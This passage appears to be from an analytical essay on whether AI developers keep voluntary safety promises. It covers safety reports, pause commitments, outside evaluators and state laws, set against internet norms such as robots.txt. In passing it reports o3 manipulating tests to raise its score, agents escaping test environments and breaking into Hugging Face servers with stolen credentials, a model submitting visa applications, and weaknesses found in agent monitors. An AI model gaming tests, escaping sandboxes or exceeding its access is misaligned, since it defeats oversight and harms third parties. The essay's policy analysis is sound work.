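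A company can earn a good grade without keeping its promises, however. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, although in February 2026 it had withdrawn the framework's best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The reviewers sharply criticised the withdrawal, but they were grading how well the company identifies, measures, treats and governs risks, and its framework remained more detailed than its rivals' on those points.

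The institute doesn't publish the individual reviewers' grades, so readers cannot see how far they disagreed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action and that several panel members share its worries. These views probably make all the grades harsher without much affecting the ranking. Mistral objects to the ranking, and told Axios that the method penalises developers who release their weights, because their customers add the safety controls themselves. But customers can also leave the controls out, and a developer that releases its weights can still publish a framework, as Meta did when it was releasing its own.

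### Late and missing safety reports

A developer's promise to publish safety reports is easier to check than most of its other promises, because anyone can compare a report's date with the model's release date. In 2025, three large developers drew criticism over their reports.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March without a safety report. It described the release as experimental, published a short model card about three weeks later and added more detail at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company denied the accusation.

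OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card and said it would not write one, because the model was not at the frontier. The wording of the White House commitments supports OpenAI, since they cover only models more powerful than the best already available, and OpenAI had stronger ones. But a company that decides for itself which models count can apply the norm to fewer of them without breaking it.

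xAI had the weakest excuse. On 9 July it released Grok 4, which it presented as the most intelligent model in the world, with no safety report at all. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly, which safety staff seldom do to a named competitor. xAI published a model card on 20 August. It finished its safety framework that month too, about three months after its own deadline.

None of the three companies is known to have lost customers or access to anything it needed. The criticism may have hurried Google and xAI, since both eventually published something. OpenAI opened a web page for its safety test results in May 2025, but it never issued a system card for GPT-4.1. The more lasting consequence came from California, which made such reports compulsory for large developers from 2026.

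### Promises to pause

A promise to hold back a dangerous model puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage when a rival hasn't made the same promise. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

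OpenAI argues that a safeguard achieves less when the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. Critics replied that the least careful developer would then set the standard for everyone. The clause does require OpenAI to consider overall risk, but the arithmetic can mislead even an honest company. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1.0%, and one unsafe model raises it to 1.5%. A second developer then weakens its safeguards and adds only 0.1 percentage points, because the first model already causes most of the harm. If four more developers do the same, each of the five can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have added 0.5 points, as much as the unsafe model did.

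OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met its conditions. Its leadership can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute recommends ending that power.

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training or release if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities, regardless of what its competitors did. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

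Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had hoped governments would follow with rules of their own, but they had not, and it thought one company could not achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

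The institute's reviewers accused the companies of changing the standards they had set for themselves, which they said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They urged Anthropic to restore the commitment. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models, and that Anthropic had therefore begun to triage.

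Anthropic may well be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but that was equally true in 2023, when it promised to pause knowing that it had rivals. The promise was valuable because it was unconditional, and outsiders who relied on it now have less reason to rely on the next one. In Anthropic's favour, it changed the policy openly and explained why, so nobody had to discover a breach.

According to the institute, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped promises to pause. At about the same time, in mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. None promised to move first. This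 is the conditional willingness that Bicchieri describes in people who follow a social norm. The proposals also do not specify what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

### Outside testing before release

Outside testers depend on the developer for access to models and for time to test them. In April 2025 METR tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before release. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR complained about the short testing period and warned that more effort would probably have drawn better performance from the models. It also found o3 manipulating tests to improve its score. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

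In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI answered that American and British government institutes, METR and two other groups had tested early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. At least one of these five testers thought it had too little time. Both accounts can be true, because a company can satisfy the norm on paper by naming outside testers, even if some of them think they had too little time.

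METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists partnerships only with OpenAI and Anthropic for its evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. METR has also published work on models whose developers did not take part, including models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each used its own internal safety tests on the other's public models (OpenAI, 2025). The models were already on sale, so the exercise could not have prevented their release.

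Outsiders who test a finished model also learn little about how the company uses its models internally. This matters more now that developers run many AI agents with access to the developers' own code and computers. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from internal use. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that developers normally hide, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

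METR also began to review Anthropic's risk reports. For a review in March, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether one of its models might sabotage the company's work. A second review in May (METR, 2026) covered the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic revised both reports during the reviews. Separately, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

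### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on all leading AI companies to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and said that Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge on 12 September. The companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

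Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR's team had started. Anthropic gives the six METR employees equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

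Five days later came METR's review of the section of Anthropic's risk report that covers misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

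An outsider who had read only the published documents would therefore have had a higher opinion of Anthropic's monitoring than METR did. The review is also evidence against the idea that METR would be lenient with its host.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had argued in September that it was not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has too few people. The review partly answers the concern about social ties, but not Gyges's objection that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

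The developer's right to redact also limits the arrangement. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the material might help other developers move faster. METR published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's judgment of what it implies, and METR warned that much of it could be interpreted in several ways.

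OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models' behaviour and inner workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily. He thought the agreements plausibly met the White House Accord but fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

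Apollo Research, one of the four, had already warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such schemes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in development decisions. Redacted reports can show the public something about access, but it is harder to see from outside whether the findings change a decision. Neither company has promised to delay a model because its evaluators object.

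### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Between Altman's pledge and these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

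Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the researchers responded with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote that the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but he said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in after an incident, disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

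OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

It is unclear from the public evidence who is right. A company may reasonably punish staff who share secrets through forbidden channels, even with a trusted organisation. OpenAI later reached an agreement with METR, so it probably did not object to METR itself, which fits its claim that the dispute was about procedure. But OpenAI has given no details that would let anyone test that claim. Its remaining staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs and that one of them blames his contact with METR. The researchers fear that this has made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. That would also hurt outside evaluators, who learn much of what they know from employees willing to talk.

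### Government testing that is voluntary in name

American officials have used the companies' practice of outside testing for their own purposes. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

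In June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model, citing national security. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July, it limited an early version to "trusted partners" at the government's request so that officials could assess the model. After the Fable 5 order, a developer could hardly regard such a request as optional.

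As of August, the White House did not plan to publish the framework it uses to vet AI models, and only a select group of companies knew the details, so nobody else could tell whether a developer had complied (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In October the government's Super Intelligence Force, a new body for overseeing AI, held its first meeting and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

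### The norms that became law

The European Union and two American states have written several of the voluntary norms into public rules. The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, which by default are those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Signatories must adopt a safety framework, assess risks that include loss of control over a model, and send the European Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model. They must normally bring in independent evaluators, and they must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

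OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only this chapter. Signing gives Mistral a stronger reason to produce a framework than its Seoul promise did. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the AI Act. Developers send their safety reports to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. Journalists and researchers may learn less from these summaries than they did from a good system card.

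California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, so delays like those at Google and xAI in 2025 would now be illegal. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks. The highest fine is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties.

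SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so the framework's wording now has legal consequences. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

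SB 53 lets companies decide what to promise. A developer may not quietly ignore its framework, but it may weaken the framework and publish its reasons, as OpenAI did in April 2025 and Anthropic did in February 2026. The institute's reviewers found that developers had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Four of those developers had also weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

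New York's legislature tried to go further with the RAISE Act, which, as passed in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. President Trump had signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

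## What the internet cases predict for AI safety norms

The effect of New York's fines of up to $3 million on a developer's conduct depends on what the developer gains by breaking a rule and how likely anyone is to notice. The cheating condition applies to both legal duties and informal promises, so it can show which of a developer's promises are fragile.

### What a developer gains and loses

If g is the gain from cheating, q the chance of detection and d the weight a firm gives to the next round, rearranging the condition gives the smallest loss per round, l, that keeps a developer to its promise:

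**l ≥ (1 − d) × g ÷ (d × q).**

The figures below are invented, but the ranking of the gains is plausible.

| Promise | Gain from breaking it, g | Chance of detection, q | Loss needed if d = 0.9 | Loss needed if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Test a model thoroughly | 5 | 0.05 | 11 | 100 |
| Hold back a dangerous model | 100 | 1 | 11 | 100 |

Careless testing needs a heavy punishment because hardly anybody would notice it. Releasing a dangerous model needs one because the prize is so large.

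A developer that skips a report gains little beyond some staff time and perhaps less embarrassment, just as a search engine in the 1990s gained little by ignoring robots.txt. Holding back a model can give rivals an advantage, as leaving a publisher's archive alone does when rivals train on it. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that competition has driven some of the progress that developers now say they want to slow.

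Some violations are also easier to detect than others. Anyone can spot a missing report, just as anyone can find a bad certificate in a public log. Careless testing is harder to detect, like eMudhra's faulty key ceremony, which two audits missed.

The loss l is small for now. No company can do to an AI developer what Google did to Entrust, and the developers that published late or not at all in 2025 are not known to have lost customers. Their position was much like AltaVista's when a single website blocked it. Lawsuits may change this. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

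The value of d is the hardest to estimate. Carriers that peer expect to exchange traffic for years. An AI developer, however, may believe that the first company to build far more capable AI will keep its lead. Such a developer has less reason to care about its standing after that point, and may act more like Bidder's Edge, which resumed crawling eBay when rivals did. A planned share sale has mixed effects, since investors want growth but also dislike scandals and lawsuits. According to Huamani and Chan, OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

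### Visible duties should outlast hidden ones

Safety reports have survived as a custom, though some were delayed in 2025 and OpenAI never issued one for GPT-4.1. Testing appears to have held up less well. METR complained in 2025 that it had too little time to test OpenAI's o3. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives pushed for faster testing and that staff concerns about security went unheeded months before the Hugging Face break-in. When METR was given access inside Anthropic, it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

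These cases fit the prediction, but outsiders learn about testing, good or bad, only when someone leaks information or an evaluator gets access. Nobody can therefore calculate a compliance rate for testing to compare with the rate for reports.

Anthropic's promise to pause was the best-known promise in the field, but that visibility did not stop the company from withdrawing it. The prediction therefore holds only for duties that are about equally hard to keep, and reporting may become harder. The digital-rights group CDT (2025) told California's AI working group that voluntary transparency was "inherently unstable" because companies' willingness changes with their business incentives. It added that these incentives may grow stronger as models become more capable, which is plausible because a report on a more dangerous model contains worse news.

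The prediction would be wrong if companies stopped publishing reports while evaluators with employee-level access repeatedly found those companies' testing as thorough as they had described.

### Developers should redefine a promise before they refuse it

OpenAI said robots.txt might not apply to visits a user had initiated, but did not announce that it would ignore the file. Developers have treated safety promises similarly. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was not at the frontier, and Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental when it opened the model to the public. OpenAI later answered a watchdog's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex by interpreting its own framework narrowly.

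Two cases do not fit the pattern of companies redefining their promises. Anthropic withdrew its pause promise openly and gave reasons, and Mistral and Z.ai missed the deadline for publishing a framework. A company probably redefines a promise when it still wants credit for making it. A company that expects neither credit nor blame can ignore the promise, as Bytespider ignores robots.txt.

A new test of these predictions is under way. On 3 December 2026 the White House published deadlines for the six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that signed its September accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards in place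 and to "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The deadlines do not require the auditors to complete any work.

If the prediction is right, all six signatories will announce an auditor on time but will differ in who qualifies as an auditor and what the auditor may see. A signatory that already works with an evaluator could name that evaluator as its auditor. A signatory's refusal to hire an auditor would count against the prediction, and so would six audits of similar depth, because they would show no erosion.

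### Firms with little reputation at stake should cheat first

The crawler evidence supports this prediction, since Bytespider crawled pages that GPTBot and ClaudeBot did not. The safety evidence is mixed. Mistral and Z.ai, which have weak safety reputations, missed the February 2025 deadline for safety frameworks. But Google and OpenAI, which have more to lose, had both released models without safety reports by April 2025, months before xAI did the same with Grok 4.

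The prediction fits the size of the breaches better. Google published a model card within weeks, and OpenAI published no report on a model weaker than its best, while xAI published nothing for six weeks about what it called the most intelligent model in the world. Limited resources could instead explain the missing frameworks, since a small company such as Mistral has fewer people to write one, but that explanation doesn't work for xAI.

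Counting broken promises also makes companies that promise little look better. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories of the White House accord, so neither can break it. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, Microsoft did sign the Dumfries House Principles, ten general commitments to human-centred AI that developers agreed after a meeting with King Charles III. Such commitments are much harder to break than a deadline.

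A fair test of whether reputation makes companies keep their promises needs a promise made by companies with both strong and weak reputations, such as the Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework. If Anthropic or Google abandoned its framework while Mistral and Z.ai published theirs and kept to them, reputation would explain little.

### Norms should harden where a gatekeeper can exclude cheats and wants to

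Certificate authorities (CAs) log their certificates because browsers refuse any that aren't logged. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, explains that this refusal stops a dishonest CA from avoiding the logs. AI has no equivalent of the browser. CircleID's *Alignment between internet governance and AI governance* contrasts the internet's naming system, whose single root gives its manager a point of control, with AI, which "has no root".

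Several kinds of organisation could still deny a developer something it needs.

| Possible gatekeeper | What it could withhold | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | computing power, a marketplace for models | it builds rival models or owns part of the developer |
| Chip supplier | new processors | the developer is a major customer |
| Large customer | revenue | it wants the best model and can't judge safety |
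| Insurer | cover against lawsuits | rich developers can bear their own losses |
| Government | permission to sell, public contracts | it wants its own firms to win |

Browser makers can exclude a certificate authority (CA) and have some reason to do so. Excluding one does them little harm, since websites can buy certificates elsewhere, while a forged certificate harms their own users. They have even acted on suspicion. According to Codecraft Papers, they removed TrustCor in 2022 after public concerns about its governance and possible ties to intelligence services. Yet Unmitigated Risk's *Safeguarding Internet Trust* describes root programmes as a burden that browser makers bear reluctantly, with badly aligned incentives.

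Chip suppliers have much less reason to act. If ten developers bought equal amounts of a supplier's processors, refusing to sell to one would cost the supplier a tenth of those sales, and most of the benefit would go to the public. Nvidia, the leading supplier, signed the White House accord as a participant alongside its customers, which gives no sign that it wants to police them. Cloud providers also have a conflict of interest, because Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI.

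Insurers would need something to check, and *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes signed certificates for high-risk AI systems that insurers and regulators could verify and issuers could revoke after a serious incident. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes building the incentive into law. A government commission would license private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits unless the body revoked their certification. In this scheme, l is the value of that protection, so it rises and falls with the threat of lawsuits.

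Governments provide the clearest evidence for the prediction. A June 2026 executive order gave American agencies up to 30 days' early access to certain models but no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). But the same month, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5, which made a voluntary review much harder to decline.

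A draft Senate bill would explicitly give Washington the power to block unsafe AI models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators also want to impose a duty of care on AI companies. The industry prefers a body of its own. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards organisation that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed modelling it on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

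A FINRA for AI would need the power to expel developers, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees as a constitutional problem. If federal law required membership, expulsion could keep a company's model off the market, and Congress generally can't give private parties that kind of coercive power unless public officials have the final say. Browser makers never faced this problem because their power didn't come from a law. An effective FINRA for AI would probably have government backing.

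The internet cases suggest that a neutral forum can help settle the wording of a rule, but that somebody else has to enforce it. The IETF wrote down the rules of robots.txt but could not make anyone follow them, while browser makers with obvious commercial interests enforced the rules for certificates. An article in Communications of the ACM takes a different lesson from the internet, attributing global trust in it to neutral governance and calling for an "IETF for AI". Roberts and Ziosi (2025) raise a further difficulty in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, arguing that it is unclear what anyone should standardise for advanced AI, when, and who should do it.

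The research organisation RAND compared AI with the internet, encryption, nuclear technology and genetic engineering, and stressed norms, partnerships between governments and companies, and the difference between physical and non-physical assets. A supplier can refuse to ship processors, which are physical, but no one can recall model weights once a developer has let people download them.

The prediction would be in doubt if an expensive norm, such as delaying a profitable model, held for several years even though nobody could punish developers for breaking it. It would also be in doubt if developers defied a gatekeeper that had excluded them and still prospered.

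### Law should follow erosion and copy the norm

California's experience fits the internet cases well. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024, then signed SB 53 in September 2025, after that year's criticism of late and missing reports. SB 53 mainly requires what the leading developers had already promised to do.

New York's act fits the pattern less well. The governor insisted on removing its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, although the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised something similar. The amended act copies the less demanding promises and omits the most demanding one.

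Europe does not fit the predicted timing. The EU gave copyright holders their opt-out in 2019, before AI companies strained robots.txt, and adopted the AI Act in 2024, before the late safety reports of 2025. A long-lived norm also does not necessarily become law. Kahle recalls that for decades opponents fought off attempts to write robots.txt into American law.

In October 2026 the White House responded to a breach in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The government's new task force told AI companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their products, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Reporting incidents was already a duty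 under the EU's Code and SB 53, so the directive extended an existing rule.

Congress has been slower. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the bills would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, all of which leading developers have already accepted in some form.

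A law that copies a norm can also limit it. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a House proposal that would write existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years. The Senate draft would override state laws too. The earlier CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 similarly overrode a California law, due to take effect weeks later, that would have required companies to get consent before sending advertising email.

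If Congress passes the Senate draft with its power to block models, the law will go well beyond copying developers' promises, since they have never promised to let officials block a model. A strict law passed while companies were still keeping their promises would contradict the prediction about timing.

### Breaches that leave no second round

Every punishment in the condition comes after the offence. Suppose a developer gains 10 by releasing a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The disaster would cost the developer everything it has, which is 1,000, and would cost everyone else 1,000,000. The expected cost is 1 for the developer and 1,000 for everyone else. Even if it knows the odds, the developer expects to gain from releasing the model, and nobody can take more than 1,000 from it afterwards.

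AI safety norms can be enforced partly by punishing smaller failures, which recur. Browser makers removed the certificate authority Entrust over late revocations, which they treated as a sign of how it would handle a real emergency. Nick Reese, a former American homeland security official, told Huamani and Chan that people should judge AI as they judge airlines, which they expect not to crash. But airlines learned much of what they know about safety from crashes that the industry survived. Repeated punishment would not work for a failure that left no survivors to learn from it, and only a check before release would help.

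### Internal safety work is harder to log than certificates

A certificate log works because a domain's owner, who is outside the CA, can recognise a certificate it never ordered. *The Architecture of Accountability*, a 2026 slide presentation, gives an example without such an outside check, in which a person promises a nutritionist a complete list of meals. The slides put question marks in the verifier's place because nobody else knows what the person ate. Safety tests pose a similar problem. A log could prove that a developer had not altered its results, but not that the developer had run the right tests or recorded all of them.

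Letting the developer run the log makes the problem worse. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, found that transparency fails when the log's operator is dishonest. A developer logging its own tests would be both the operator and the party under scrutiny.

Some safety work can be logged or repeated. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that records an AI agent's actions on a computer in the kind of tree that certificate logs use. It cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took only 3 kilobytes. *Safety cases we can check together* proposes letting the public replay a developer's safety tests. A developer could also publish a hash of its test plan before testing starts, so that an auditor could later detect any test the developer had quietly dropped, though none of these methods would expose a poor plan.

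Other records already exist outside the developer's control. An August 2026 article on CircleID compared incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments. The longest went unnoticed for about three months, but ordinary network equipment detected the incident involving Alibaba's model while it was under way. The article proposes adapting such equipment to monitor AI traffic, which would raise q for this kind of failure without the developer's cooperation.

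### Few developers, each with a state behind it

A small number of leading developers makes cooperation easier, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose n companies share a yearly profit P equally while all of them keep a norm. If one breaks it, that company takes the whole of P for a year, after which the others retaliate and nobody earns anything. Keeping the norm is worth P ÷ n every year, or P ÷ (n × (1 − d)) in today's terms, so cooperation pays when

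d ≥ 1 − 1 ÷ n.

With three companies, d has to be at least about 0.67. With ten, it has to be at least 0.9.

But a company that expects a lasting lead does not expect its profits to vanish after a year. And not every company cooperates. A reader of *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, an online essay about standards for transformative AI, objected that such standards could slow the most responsible developers and let one of the least responsible win. Anthropic made much the same argument when it withdrew its promise to pause. Having so few companies has another drawback under Bicchieri's theory. If there are three, each watches only two others, so when one stops cooperating, the remaining two each see half as much cooperation as before.

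Governments may also want their own developers to cheat. Huamani and Chan list resistance from President Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown, and describe a White House that does not want to lose its lead over China. The web's certificate system shows that private companies can sometimes enforce a rule when states will not. *WebPKI and governance of Trust* (2023) describes the system as a global collective good that private companies provide while governments are reluctant to share information or give up authority. Google, for example, excluded Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom, whose certificates carried the cabinet's name.

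AI has no private gatekeeper with comparable reach, and the most likely candidates, chip suppliers and cloud providers, need their home governments' goodwill. But governments object to some kinds of cheating. The US government acted against Anthropic twice in 2026, over Fable 5 and after the visa applications. It will probably be more willing to tolerate a developer that moves faster than other countries would like than one whose models interfere with the US government's own systems.

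### Choosing famous cases

Robots.txt, mail blocklists and certificate authorities are famous partly because their rules lasted long enough for people to argue about them. A rule that collapsed within a month would have left little trace, so these cases probably make voluntary norms look sturdier than they are. Including Do Not Track, which failed, reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because Do Not Track is famous too.

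The norms held for search engines, which had little to gain from cheating, and for certificate authorities, which could lose their whole business, but not for spammers, who had little to lose. Because the predictions came from these cases, only the AI record can test them, and it covers three years and about a dozen companies. If each of five predictions independently had an even chance of coming true by luck, at least three would come true half the time.

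A better test would use promises whose outcome nobody yet knows. The White House accord, which has six signatories and two deadlines, is a good candidate if observers write down now what they would accept as an external auditor.
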